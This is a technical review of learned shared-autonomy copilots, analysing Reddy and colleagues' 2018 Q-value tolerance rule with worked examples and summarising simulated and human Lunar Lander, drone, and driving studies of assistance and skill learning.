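The rule starts by subtracting the lowest Q-value from all the others:

Q′(s̃, a) = Q(s̃, a) − min Q(s̃, a′)

where the minimum is over all the actions a′. The worst action now has a Q′ of 0. An action is feasible if

Q′(s̃, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s̃, a*)

where a* is the best action and α is the tolerance, a number from 0 to 1. The copilot carries out the feasible action with the highest similarity f(a, aʰ) to the pilot's command aʰ.

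The tolerance α can also be read as a fraction of the gap in value between the best and worst actions. When α is 0.3, an allowed action's value can fall below the best by up to 30% of that gap.

The rule subtracts the lowest Q-value from all of them because Q-values are often negative. Suppose three actions are worth −10, −20 and −30, and α is 0.5. Without the subtraction, the threshold would be half of −10, or −5, and even the best action would fall below it, leaving the copilot nothing to choose from. After the subtraction, the values are 20, 10 and 0, the threshold is 10, and the first two actions pass.

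The similarity function counts the components on which two actions agree. In Lunar Lander, "left, engine on" and "left, engine off" agree on steering but not on the engine, so their similarity is 1 out of 2.

### An example with six actions

Say the lander is falling too fast, and the pilot commands "left, engine off". The Q-values below are invented. The last column gives the lowest tolerance at which each action becomes feasible.

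| Action | Q | Q′ | Similarity to command | Feasible from α = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, engine off (the command) | −10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Left, engine on | 20 | 30 | 1 | 0.4 |
| No steering, engine off | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.6 |
| No steering, engine on | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, engine off | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Right, engine on | 30 | 40 | 0 | 0.2 |

At α = 0, only the best action is feasible, so the copilot fires the engine and doesn't steer. The pilot's command has no direct effect, though it has already influenced the Q-values.

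At α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × 50 = 25. Three actions pass, all with the engine on, and "left, engine on" is the closest to the command. The lander slows down and still goes left, so the pilot can see that the steering works. The rule was designed for this kind of compromise, which gives up some value because the chosen action is worth 20 and the best one 40.

At α = 1, the threshold is 0 and the copilot follows the command.

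At α = 0.6, the threshold is 20, and "no steering, engine off" just passes. That action matches the command on the engine, while "left, engine on" matches it on the steering, so both have a similarity of 1. The formula doesn't break the tie, but choosing the action with the higher Q-value would be a sensible addition, and here it would keep the engine on.

From α = 0.8, "right, engine off" joins the tie, even though it steers in the opposite direction from the command. The similarity function only counts matches, so it treats "right" and "no steering" as equally far from "left". Going right after pressing left would probably confuse a pilot more than any of the other outcomes. Scoring "no steering" as halfway between left and right would prevent this.

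### Setting the tolerance

Reddy and colleagues set the tolerance α to 0.6 for human players, a value chosen by judgement to suit the game's difficulty and the average player's skill. When a player pressed no key, the tolerance dropped to 0 and the copilot flew alone. Players could press an extra key to command "do nothing", which kept the tolerance at 0.6. Without that key, the copilot could not have distinguished a player who wanted to coast from one who wanted it to take over.

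On the real drone, the tolerance was 0 when the pilot pressed nothing and 1 when the pilot pressed any key. A tolerance of 1 lets every command through, so the copilot never corrected a command and flew only when the pilot pressed nothing. The drone flights tested turn-taking between pilot and copilot, and the evidence for intermediate tolerances comes from the game.

The need to tune α is still a complaint about these methods. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), which proposes a different way to decide when to intervene, says earlier work depends critically on a setting of this kind that researchers have to find by experiment. Reddy's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, repeats the 2018 formula unchanged.

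### What the tolerance does and doesn't control

Some further properties of the rule follow from its formula by simple algebra, but Reddy and colleagues discuss only one of them. Multiplying all the Q-values by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which action the rule chooses. They designed the rule this way so that someone who doubles every reward, for example, can keep the same tolerance.

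The analysis also shows that the copilot can override the pilot even when following the command would do almost no harm. If all the Q-values in the example are divided by 1,000 and then increased by 500, they range from 499.99 to 500.04. The worst action is then only 0.05 below the best, but the copilot overrides exactly the same commands as before. Q-values might be this close together high above the ground, where there is plenty of time to correct a mistake.

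Errors in the Q-values make this problem worse, and learned Q-values always have some error. When the network's errors are larger than the real differences between actions, the ranking is mostly noise. The rule still rescales these values to the full range from best to worst and overrides commands based on the result, without requiring any minimum gain.

A fixed margin would supply one. The copilot could accept any command whose Q-value is within, say, 2 points of the best. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, consider this option for a system that shows clinicians a set of nearly equivalent treatments and lets them choose. They prefer a proportional margin, because a loss that is acceptable for a fairly healthy patient could be devastating for a very sick one. But their proportion is of the whole value and not of the gap between best and worst. In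 its simplest form, an action passes if

Q*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s)

where Q* gives the values under optimal behaviour, V* is the value of the best action, and ζ plays the part of α. With values between 499.99 and 500.04 and a ζ of 0.05, every action passes. This version leaves people alone when little is at stake, which the 2018 rule doesn't do. It only works if the best available value is never negative, however, and a game with large penalties for crashing can easily break that condition.

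The copilot also overrides the worst-valued command whenever the tolerance α is below 1, even at 0.99, unless all the actions are equally good. This is because the worst action's Q′ is 0 and the threshold is above 0. If a machine has only two actions, the copilot takes the better one at every tolerance below 1, so raising α has no effect until it reaches 1.

The threshold also depends on actions the user did not command. If "right, engine off" would send the lander into a cliff, its Q-value might be −1,000 instead of 0. The command "left, engine off" is still worth −10 and the best action 40, but subtracting the lowest Q-value now turns these into 990 and 1,040. The command therefore passes at a tolerance of 0.05, whereas before it failed at every tolerance below 1.

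This could be useful near a cliff, where a copilot that blocks only the fatal action leaves the pilot plenty of freedom. But at α = 0.6, the threshold in this case is 416, which corresponds to an original Q-value of −584, so an action worth −500 would be allowed. The tolerance limits how bad an action can be compared with the worst one available, which is a poor guide to how much harm the pilot can do.

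### Q-values that assume a perfect next step

Another problem is that the training target calculates each action's value as if the copilot would take the best action next. The copilot instead takes the action nearest to the pilot's command, which isn't always the best one.

Consider again the drone at the edge of the landing pad, where descending at once is worth 5 and sliding sideways first is worth 8. The 8 assumes that the drone then lands properly, for a reward of 10. Now suppose that the pilot is equally likely to command the good landing or a bad one worth −10, and that there is also a lamp post within reach after the slide. Hitting it would be worth −100. With α = 0.6, the following happens:

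- In the first step, the pilot commands a descent. It is the worse of two actions, so the copilot overrides it and slides.
- In the second step, the three options have Q′ values of 110, 90 and 0, and the threshold is 44. The bad landing passes, so the copilot lets the pilot make either landing.

With an even chance of either landing, the slide is worth only −1. The copilot's values for the landings are exact, but it calculated the slide's value as if it would fly the next step by itself, and so replaced an action worth 5 with one worth −1.

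One remedy is to build the target from the action the rule would actually take next. The copilot would then learn that sliding is worth −1 with this pilot and would accept the descent. But the Q-values would be valid for only one pilot at one tolerance. Q-values that assume the best next action don't depend on the pilot and tolerance in this way, so in principle a user can change α without retraining.

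Small losses can also add up when each one looks acceptable. Suppose a task has ten steps and a possible final reward of 100. At each step, one action keeps all the remaining reward, a second loses a tenth of it, and a third loses all of it. With α = 0.1, the second action is always feasible. A pilot who always chooses it ends up with 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, even though every step was within 10% of the best available.

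Tang and colleagues identify this flaw in the simple form of their own rule. That form applies a threshold to Q-values that assume optimal behaviour afterwards, so it can't guarantee that the whole sequence of actions will be near-optimal. To fix this, they judge each action by the worst that could follow, replacing the value of the best next action in the training target with that of the worst one the rule would still allow. If no next action qualifies, they use the best one. They prove that this procedure converges on a set of actions with the required guarantee, provided that rewards are never negative and the task can't return to an earlier state.

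The idea of guaranteeing worst-case performance comes from earlier work on medical decisions. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, argue that doctors are unlikely to accept a system that dictates a single treatment. They propose giving the user a set of actions in each state, with a limit on how much the user can lose overall by choosing freely from these sets. In a web navigation experiment, people given such hints did better than either people or the computer alone.

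The guarantee, however, greatly limits the user's freedom. In the ten-step task, the method of Tang and colleagues would allow the second action only at the last step, because using it earlier and again at the end would bring a total loss of more than 10%. A landing can take 1,000 steps, and a pilot with a real choice at only one of them would have almost no control over the flight.

Another difference is that a doctor reads the list of options before deciding, while a pilot presses a key without knowing which actions are feasible and finds out from what the machine does.

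### How much a pilot could lose

The rule has a weak guarantee of its own. Suppose the copilot has exact optimal Q-values for the pilot's true goal, and let G be the largest gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions in any state. A feasible action's Q-value falls below the best by at most a fraction α of the gap in that state, so taking it lowers the expected return by at most αG compared with acting optimally from then on.

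These losses add up over the flight. Each Q-value already assumes perfect behaviour afterwards, so any later mistake counts as a separate loss, and the discount factor shrinks the losses that come later. The total is therefore at most

αG + γαG + γ²αG + … = αG/(1 − γ)

With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 60G. If G is 50, as in the example with six actions, the pilot could lose up to 3,000 in a situation where the best action is worth 40, so the limit is too loose to be reassuring. Cutting α to 0.06 would still leave it at 300.

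Part of the reason is that the calculation covers every possible pilot, including one who tries to do as much damage as the rule permits. Real pilots make better choices, and the rule may work well with them, but only trials with pilots can show whether it does. The calculation also assumes exact values, which is very optimistic for a copilot that has to guess the goal.

### Blocking a command instead of replacing it

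Reddy and colleagues took part of their inspiration from methods that adjust a person's input as little as possible to keep a machine stable. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2018) describe one such method in *Learning Models for Shared Control of Human-Machine Systems with Unknown Dynamics*. It also learns from data and uses a lunar lander, but its assistant only lets the user's command through or blocks it, and never supplies an action of its own.

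The assistant first uses recordings of people flying the lander to learn how it moves. It does this with the Koopman operator, which describes a complicated system with a linear rule but usually requires tracking many more quantities. Broad and colleagues tracked only the lander's position, heading, speeds and thruster inputs, plus a constant, so their model was plain linear. A standard method then uses this model to compute the best thrust for reaching the goal at each moment. The assistant compares this thrust with the pilot's input, separately for the main engine and the side thrusters, and removes any input that points the opposite way.

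The size of the input doesn't matter. If the best side thrust is 0.2 to the right, a command of 0.9 to the right passes, even though it is more than four times as strong, while a command of 0.1 to the left becomes zero. The 2018 threshold distinguishes better between commands here, because a Q-value reflects where an action leads, not just its direction.

A more basic limitation of blocking is that it can only remove the pilot's inputs. In the six-action example, the lander needed its main engine, which the pilot had left off, and a blocking assistant can't turn it on. The best it can do is cancel the steering, which gives "no steering, engine off" and a value of 10. The threshold rule at α = 0.5 reaches a value of 20.

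Sixteen people tried the blocking assistant with a game controller. Each made ten attempts without help and ten with each of three versions of the assistant, in varying order. One version had learned from the person's own flying, one from three other novices and one from an expert. People with the assistant didn't succeed significantly more often (p = 0.28). Their successful attempts were faster and followed shorter paths, and they spent more of their time near the goal even in failed attempts.

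Success rates didn't rise, and Broad and colleagues think this is because the assistant only blocks, so the outcome still depends on the pilot's skill. It made no significant difference whose flying the assistant had learned from, and the learned models were almost identical. This suggests that the models mostly captured the physics of the lander, which is the same for everyone, although the simple linear model may have been unable to represent personal differences. A later version, *Data-driven Koopman Operators for Model-based Shared Control of Human-Machine Systems* (2020), pairs the learned model with a nonlinear controller that searches for short, well-timed bursts of thrust.

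The blocking assistant also needs the goal's location, which stayed the same throughout the study. Without it, the assistant can't determine the best thrust to compare with the pilot's input. The 2018 copilot can work without the goal's location, but it needs much more training.

Broad and colleagues considered carrying out the best thrust whenever the pilot's input disagreed with it, but decided against it because they believed pilots would find it harder to understand how their inputs affected the lander. Reddy's group had the same worry and chose the acceptable action nearest to the pilot's command. Replacing a command with a similar one gives the pilot more help than blocking it, but the pilot then has to work out from the lander's movement which part of it they caused. When a command is blocked, the pilot at least knows that the lander's next movement isn't due to a thrust somebody else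 chose.

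## How the 2018 rule performed with simulated and human pilots

Reddy and colleagues tested the rule with simulated pilots playing Lunar Lander, twelve people playing the same game, and four people flying a real drone. The simulations cover the widest range of conditions, because a computer can fly thousands of landings at many different tolerances. Simulated pilots react to where the lander is, but unlike people, they don't get confused or change their habits when the copilot ignores them.

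### Three pilots with different weaknesses

An attempt at Lunar Lander ends when the lander crashes, flies out of bounds, comes to rest on the ground or runs out of time after 1,000 steps, which is 20 seconds at normal speed. An attempt can therefore fail without a crash, for example if the lander touches down safely in the wrong place or is still in the air when time runs out.

Two of the simulated pilots are impaired copies of one expert agent, which Reddy and colleagues trained with deep Q-learning and gave the location of the flags. They call the original agent optimal, although it lands between the flags only 72% of the time and crashes 3%.

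The laggy pilot follows the expert but can't change actions quickly. At each step, it has an 85% chance of repeating its previous action, so it makes a new choice every 6.7 steps on average, or about every 0.13 seconds. Few people could react faster than that, yet the delay cuts the expert's success rate from 72% to 15%.

The noisy pilot follows the expert 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of six actions at random, like someone who sometimes hits the wrong key. Some random picks are correct, so only about a quarter of its commands are wrong.

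The sensor pilot represents a person who is willing to indicate where to land but not to fly the lander. It fires the side thruster that pushes the lander towards the flags and never uses the main engine. It always crashes when it flies alone.

The table gives the results for each pilot alone and with a copilot trained alongside it. In the last row, the pilot always commands "do nothing", so the copilot flies by itself. The "neither" column is what remains after successes and crashes.

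| Pilot | Success | Crash | Neither | Tolerance α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15.0% → 28.7% | 75.0% → 18.6% | 10.0% → 52.7% | 0.8 |
| Noisy | 15.0% → 24.0% | 70.0% → 16.0% | 15.0% → 60.0% | 0.5 |
| Sensor | 0% → 6.0% | 100% → 65.0% | 0% → 29.0% | 0.2 |
| None (copilot only) | 2.6% | 15.6% | 81.8% | 0 |

The laggy pilot and its copilot did better together than either did alone, as Reddy and colleagues had predicted. The pair also used less fuel and flew more steadily. The noisy pilot's gain in success is less certain because the figures for pilots flying alone come from only 100 attempts each, and chance can easily move a 15% success rate by 7 percentage points in either direction in a sample that small.

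For all three pilots, the copilot reduced crashes much more than it increased successful landings. The laggy pilot's crash rate fell by 56 percentage points and its success rate rose by 14, or about one extra success for every four crashes avoided. The noisy pilot gained one for every six. The copilot was evidently much better at preventing crashes than at getting the lander to the flags, which is unsurprising because its training reward penalized speed and tilt at every step but depended on the flags only at the end of an attempt.

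The sensor pilot's results are much worse than the other pilots'. The copilot crashed 15.6% of the time by itself and 65% of the time with this pilot, while success rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. The rule probably explains some of the crashes. The sensor pilot always commands "engine off", so whenever an action with the engine off passes the threshold, the rule tends to select it, even if firing the engine would be somewhat better. Many of these slightly worse choices together can cause a hard landing.

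The 2018 method did worse when *AvE* (2020) tested it as a baseline with the same kinds of simulated pilot. *AvE* proposes rewarding a copilot for keeping the person able to influence what happens. The baseline's success rate was 38.4% with one pilot and below 9% with the other three, so at least one of the laggy and noisy pilots did far worse than in 2018, and worse than the 15% it had managed then without help. Different training settings could be responsible, but the gap suggests that the method is sensitive to them.

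### The best tolerance for each pilot

Reddy and colleagues also varied the tolerance α for each pilot. The sensor pilot succeeded most often at α = 0, where the copilot always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The laggy and noisy pilots did best at around 0.5. The table gives different values for the sensor pilot (0.2) and the laggy pilot (0.8), perhaps because the researchers changed the feedback reward when varying α to improve results with the sensor pilot.

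It makes sense that the sensor pilot does best at α = 0, because its commands are useful for showing where to go but terrible to carry out. The copilot observes each command, so it can still use it to work out where the flags are without having to take a similar action.

It is less obvious why a tolerance above 0 should help the other two pilots. The usual argument, that people steer badly when the machine ignores them, doesn't apply to these pilots. If the copilot's Q-values were perfect, always taking the best action should have worked at least as well.

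This is probably because the Q-values were still far from perfect after a few hundred attempts. The laggy and noisy pilots are impaired experts that have access to the flags' positions, so a copilot that stays close to their commands benefits from some of their skill. Reddy and colleagues similarly note that, early in training, a copilot with a high enough tolerance and a fairly good pilot starts at the pilot's level and improves on it, instead of starting with random behaviour.

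If this explanation is right, the best tolerance for a simulated pilot should fall as its copilot improves. Either way, the experiment supports intermediate tolerances by showing that a weak copilot can benefit from a skilled pilot. The rule was motivated by a different idea, that a person needs to see their commands take effect, and the experiment does not settle whether this is true.

### When the copilot can infer the goal

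The copilots in the table received only the pilot's raw command. Reddy and colleagues compared them with two versions that infer the pilot's goal, one with a prediction network and the other with Bayes' rule. They tested all three with the laggy pilot over a range of randomly drawn tolerances.

Bayes' rule and the prediction network both did better than the raw-command version, by an amount that depended on the tolerance. Bayes' rule did best, so the older approach of inferring the goal is still better when its assumptions hold. Reddy and colleagues recommend Bayes' rule if a roughly correct model of the pilot is available, and the prediction network if only the possible goals are known. The raw-command version is for tasks where neither is available.

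The choice of the laggy pilot favoured the version with Bayes' rule. That version assumes that pilots prefer commands with high Q-values, and the laggy pilot is an expert that sometimes repeats its last command. The sensor pilot would have been a harder case, because it never uses the main engine and no expert flies that way. The goals were also simple, since the flags only move left or right.

### Training with one pilot and flying with another

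A copilot trained with one pilot might adapt to that pilot's mistakes. To test this, Reddy and colleagues trained a copilot with each type of pilot, then tested every copilot with every type. The table gives the success rate over 100 attempts for each combination.

| Copilot trained with | Flown with none | Flown with sensor | Flown with laggy | Flown with noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
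| Sensor | 18% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Laggy | 0% | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Noisy | 10% | 10% | 38% | 21% |

The sensor pilot succeeded 46% of the time with the copilot that had trained with it and at most 10% with any other. Reddy and colleagues say this is because the sensor pilot signals a direction, while the other two pilots try to fly.

The copilots trained with the laggy and noisy pilots showed no sign of adapting to them individually. The laggy pilot did best with the noisy pilot's copilot (38%), and the noisy pilot did slightly worse with its own copilot (21%) than with two of the others (23%). With 100 attempts each, differences this small could easily be due to chance. If anything, the copilot trained with the sensor pilot worked best across the different pilots. It may have learned more about flying because its pilot contributed so little.

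The same copilot provides the clearest evidence that the method can infer a hidden goal from raw commands. When the pilot did nothing, the copilot succeeded 18% of the time, which must have been luck because it had no information about where the flags were. With directions from the sensor pilot, which can't land at all on its own, it succeeded 46% of the time. Only the directions differed between the two conditions.

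However, 46% is far above the 6% that the sensor pilot achieved in the main experiment. Reddy and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used the modified feedback reward here too.

The results for the copilot trained without a pilot matter most for the human studies, which began with copilots of this kind. This copilot helped the laggy pilot about as much as any other copilot did, and Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining without people can save them time. But the noisy pilot succeeded only 4% of the time with its help, compared with 15% alone in the main experiment.

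This may be partly because the copilot saw only "do nothing" commands during training, so its Q-values for any other command are little more than guesses. A high tolerance lets most of the pilot's commands through, so inaccurate Q-values do less harm. In the main experiment, the tolerance was higher for the laggy pilot than for the noisy one, and the same may have been true here. A copilot pretrained this way could make a person fly worse until it has learned from that person's flying.

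### Twelve people play Lunar Lander

For the human study, Reddy and colleagues recruited eleven men and one woman with an average age of 24. Each learned the rules, practised for 20 attempts, and then played 30 attempts alone and 30 with the copilot. The researchers varied which condition came first so that practice wouldn't systematically favour either one.

They also gave the lander sturdier legs that could survive a rougher touchdown, because the standard version of the game was too hard for people. The copilot trained first without a pilot, then on data from the person it was helping. Its tolerance was 0.6 while the player pressed a key and 0 otherwise.

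Players flying alone took winding paths, with sudden drops and awkward corrections, while those same players descended smoothly and gradually with the copilot. Every player landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot. Both differences were statistically significant (F(1,11) = 165.0 for successes and F(1,11) = 260.0 for crashes, both p < 0.0001).

These F values are very large for twelve people. With only two conditions, they imply that the average gain in success was about 3.7 times the standard deviation of the gains across players, and that the average fall in crashes was about 4.7 times the standard deviation of the falls. The benefit was therefore very consistent across players.

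The paper and Reddy's dissertation chart each player's success and crash rates but don't give the averages in their text, so it is harder to determine the size of the benefit in percentage points. Reddy and colleagues say only that people rarely beat the game alone and did much better with a copilot. For a rough comparison, eight people in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* succeeded 14% of the time alone and 68.2% of the time with a different learned copilot.

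Reddy and colleagues also found that all twelve players, when assisted by the copilot, both succeeded and crashed significantly more often than the copilot did flying alone (p < 0.01 for every comparison).

The extra crashes come partly from attempting the task. A copilot that isn't given the flags' location can't aim for them, and in the simulations more than 80% of its flights ended in neither a success nor a crash. A player trying to reach the flags has to steer, often close to the ground, and at a tolerance of 0.6 the copilot lets many imperfect commands through. In a video game, it is easy to accept more crashes in exchange for reaching the flags more often. For an expensive drone or one flying near people, a copilot that crashes less but often misses the target might be better.

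In the recordings, players and copilots together also switched between actions faster than players did alone, which made the lander easier to stabilize. Some of the benefit may therefore have come simply from the copilot's speed, since it chose a new action 50 times a second, faster than a person can.

### Too much control, but still preferred

After playing, the participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. Reddy's dissertation lists all the ratings, and the table groups some of them.

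| Statement about the copilot (paraphrased) | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helped me avoid crashes | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6.17 |
| I prefer playing with it | 1 | 0 | 11 | 6.17 |
| It helped me land between the flags | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4.83 |
| I understood what it was trying to do | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4.75 |
| It was too aggressive and left me too little control | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4.67 |
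| I could anticipate what it would do | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.17 |
| It helped me land before time ran out | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3.92 |

The players' impressions match the simulations. Everyone thought the copilot helped prevent crashes, but they were less sure it helped them reach the flags.

Seven of the twelve Lunar Lander players felt that the copilot left them too little control, but eleven preferred playing with it, so at least six held both opinions. Javdani and colleagues had a less favourable result with their robot arm, where people finished faster with more assistance but didn't prefer it. However, their participants were choosing between two robots that both helped, while ten of the Lunar Lander players agreed that the game was too difficult. People may be much more willing to give up control when they would otherwise crash.

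Players also found the copilot somewhat inconsistent, and some felt that it stabilized the lander so aggressively that the descent became too slow. A slow descent is to be expected because the reward penalizes speed, but the game has a 20-second limit, so a player who descends too slowly can run out of time to land.

The inconsistency has several possible causes. The copilot's behaviour changed abruptly whenever the player released the keys, because the tolerance jumped from 0.6 to 0. Even with a key held down, the same command could pass at one moment and fail at the next as the Q-values around it changed. Players had no display of the threshold and had to guess from the lander's movement. They split evenly on whether they could anticipate the copilot. (The dissertation marks this answer as significantly different from neutral, but with five people on each side, that is evidently a mistake.)

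All twelve players agreed that they played differently with the copilot, nine of them strongly. The simulated pilots never changed how they played. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people will adapt to the copilot and suggest that accounting for this could improve its training. This adaptation also limits what the simulations can show about the best tolerance for a person, since a player might become lazier, more daring or more careful at each setting.

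### Landing a drone with the camera on a target

The last experiment used a real quadrotor, a Parrot AR-Drone 2, in an indoor flight room. The pilot had 30 seconds to land it on a small square pad with its camera pointing at a red chair, a gray chair, some white styrofoam boards or a door. The experimenters picked the object at random before each flight. Such a drone could serve as a movable security camera.

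The pilot knew which object to point the drone's camera at but could see only the camera's view, which made the landing pad hard to find. The copilot received the drone's position relative to the pad from a motion-capture system, but not the identity of the target object. It therefore always had the location of the landing site, whereas in Lunar Lander only the pilot knew it.

At each step, the drone could move in one of four directions, descend or hover, while turning left, turning right or not turning, which gave 18 possible actions. The motion-capture system checked whether the drone had landed on the pad, and an experimenter pressed a button to record whether the camera was on the right object. A "crash" meant leaving the flight area or landing outside the pad, even gently.

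Three men and one woman took part, with an average age of 23. They had two practice flights, then made 20 flights alone and 20 with the copilot. They rarely reached the pad alone but reached it consistently with the copilot. The increase in successes (F(1,3) = 44.1, p < 0.01) and the decrease in crashes (F(1,3) = 62.3, p < 0.01) were both statistically significant. As in the game, each person with the copilot succeeded more often than the copilot alone but also crashed more often. Reddy and colleagues describe the evidence from such a small group as mainly anecdotal.

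The tolerance was 1 while the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the pilot had control while pressing a key and the copilot had it the rest of the time. If a pilot had steered the drone out of bounds, the copilot would not have intervened until the pilot released the key.

When flying alone, the pilots gave commands at a steady rate throughout the flight. With the copilot, they first turned the drone until the camera pointed at the object, then mostly left the keys alone while the copilot flew to the pad. The copilot had to get there without turning the camera away, since it had no information about where the camera was supposed to point.

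All four pilots gave the highest possible score for understanding what the copilot was trying to do, compared with an average of 4.75 in the game. Taking turns may be easier to understand than having your commands adjusted as you give them, although the two studies also differed in the task, the machine and the people. When asked whether they preferred flying with the copilot, three of the four pilots agreed and the fourth gave the lowest possible score.

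Because the pad's location was known, a conventional autopilot could probably have given much of the same help by holding its heading and flying to the pad whenever the pilot released the keys. The experiment shows that a copilot pretrained in a crude simulation can work with a person on a real drone. That was worth establishing, but it has little bearing on how to choose between a person's command and a better action.

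### Which part of the method helped

All the evidence about how intermediate tolerances work for people therefore comes from twelve people who played Lunar Lander either without a copilot or with one whose tolerance (α) was 0.6. Other tolerances, such as 0.3 or 0.8, might have produced more landings, fewer complaints or both.

The study also can't show how much of the improvement came from the threshold rule. When a player released the keys, the copilot flew alone. When a player pressed a key, the copilot got a clue about where the flags were and might also replace the command. Any of these three effects could account for much of the improvement, and the paper doesn't report how often the copilot intervened or how much of each flight it controlled alone.

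It is also unclear how much the copilot learned from each player, because no group played with a copilot that had only been pretrained. The later training may have been essential, since a copilot with only pretraining served the noisy simulated pilot badly. But only seven of the twelve players agreed that the copilot got better, while three were neutral and two disagreed.

The most informative missing condition is a copilot with a tolerance of 0, which would always take the action with the highest Q-value, even while the player is pressing a key. It would still use the player's commands to infer the goal, but would not try to match them. The "copilot alone" condition is not a substitute, because that copilot received no commands and so had no information about the flags. If players had landed just as often with a tolerance of 0, the threshold would have been unnecessary for performance, though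 players might still have liked having it. If their steering had become erratic, that would have been direct evidence for the claim behind the design, that people give worse commands when a copilot keeps ignoring them.

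## Helping less often: support for learners and limits on interventions

The 2018 copilot corrects every command that falls below its threshold. Two later methods are designed to intervene less often. One leaves some of the pilot's mistakes uncorrected so that the pilot can learn to fly without help. The other limits how many commands the copilot changes, on the assumption that people dislike losing control.

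### What constant correction hides

One reason assistance can erode skill, according to Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) in *Proximal State Nudging*, is that people may credit a good result to their own wrong input. Suppose a beginner at Lunar Lander keeps commanding "left, engine off" when the lander is falling too fast. The copilot fires the engine each time and the lander touches down gently, so the command seems to the beginner to work.

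Constant correction also keeps learners out of situations they need to practise. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a student racing driver who takes a corner well from the ideal line but can't recover after drifting wide. A copilot that never lets the car drift wide gives this student no chance to practise recovering.

Neither problem is visible while the copilot is on. *Learning Versus Performance*, a psychology review, reports that performance during training is often an unreliable guide to lasting learning. An experimenter therefore has to switch the copilot off to find out what a pilot has learned.

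### Correcting some mistakes and not others

Bragg and Brunskill (2020), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, argue that assistance should often help people learn a task or keep up a skill as well as perform it. Their algorithm, Stochastic Q Bumpers, starts from the gap in value between the best action a* and the pilot's command aʰ:

ΔQ = Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, aʰ)

If the gap is below a threshold, the pilot's command goes through. Above the threshold, the copilot may replace the command with the best action, with a probability proportional to the gap. Small mistakes therefore usually have consequences, while the copilot usually prevents large ones.

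The table applies this to the earlier example in which the best action, "no steering, engine on", is worth 40, using a threshold of 5 and a 1% chance of correction for each point of the gap. It also includes a disastrous command worth −50. The last column gives the average result a learner would see after each command if everyone flew perfectly from then on.

| Command | True value | Chance of correction | Average result |
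|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, engine on | 40 | 0% | 40 |
| Right, engine on | 30 | 10% | 31 |
| Left, engine off | −10 | 50% | 15 |
| Disastrous command | −50 | 90% | 31 |

If the copilot always replaced the command with the best action, all four commands would appear to be worth 40, and the learner would have no reason to prefer any of them. When it is partly random whether the copilot corrects a command, "left, engine off" looks clearly worse than the best action.

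The last row shows a weakness. The copilot corrects the disastrous command so often that a learner who takes full credit for the results would rate that command as highly as a slightly imperfect one. With these numbers, once the gap exceeds 50, the learner rates worse mistakes more highly. That may be acceptable in a real aircraft, where nobody should have to crash to learn, but the learner would need to find out about the worst mistakes in some other way.

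Unlike the 2018 rule, this rule uses the size of the gap rather than its share of the range from best to worst, so the copilot doesn't intervene when all the actions are nearly equal. But anyone who rescales the rewards has to reset the threshold and the correction rate. The copilot also doesn't favor actions close to the command, so a pilot who presses left may see the lander stop steering altogether.

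Like the 2018 rule, Stochastic Q Bumpers uses Q-values that assume the pilot will act perfectly afterwards, and beginners are the least likely to do so. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues raise the same concern about chess, where recommending the best move can make a player do worse if they can't find the moves that have to follow it.

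### Tests on simulated students

Bragg and Brunskill report that their algorithm greatly improved learning in several tasks, including a complex flight-control task, while still giving a high level of support. Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans* that these learners were simulated.

*Proximal State Nudging* includes a later comparison, also with simulated students. Each student was a Q-learning agent that started as a beginner in Lunar Lander and practised for 300 episodes with one kind of assistance or none. The researchers measured how well it flew with help and alone. Stochastic Q Bumpers and the 2018 rule both produced high rewards while the help was on. Students without help crashed often and learned slowly.

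Students trained with the researchers' own method, Proximal State Nudging, performed best without help. The method estimates how "learnable" each state is from the difference between the reward a student can expect there with and without assistance. The difference is small if the student can already manage alone or fails even with help. The copilot then looks a few steps ahead and picks actions that lead towards learnable states as well as high rewards. It also reduces its share of control in learnable states so that the student can see what their own actions do.

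Students trained this way landed without help more often than students from any other group, including those who had practised alone. But 300 episodes is only about enough for an unassisted student to start landing successfully, so the experiment doesn't show which group would do better after longer practice.

These students also differ from people in that they can't mistake the copilot's actions for their own, because in Srivastava and colleagues' algorithm the student's record of each step contains the action the machine carried out, not the one the student chose. The experiment therefore tests whether assistance leads students to useful situations, but not the effect of confusion over who did what, which was half the reason for limiting assistance.

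### People learning to race and park

The same researchers then taught 60 people, mostly university students, to drive in a simulator. Half drove laps of a racetrack and half practised parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary blending that gave the computer 80% of the control, and ten alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

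On the racetrack, people trained with Proximal State Nudging improved their lap times about five times as much as those trained with blending. They also had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as people who practised alone. But the people who practised alone improved their lap times the most, and the difference was statistically significant. This matters because everyone had been told to finish the lap as quickly as possible. Proximal State Nudging did better at making the driving smoother and more like an expert's.

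In the parking task, Proximal State Nudging's advantage over blending was clearest when the car started at an angle people hadn't practised, where the gain was more than seven times as large. People using Proximal State Nudging had fewer collisions during practice than people parking alone, but people using blending had fewer still.

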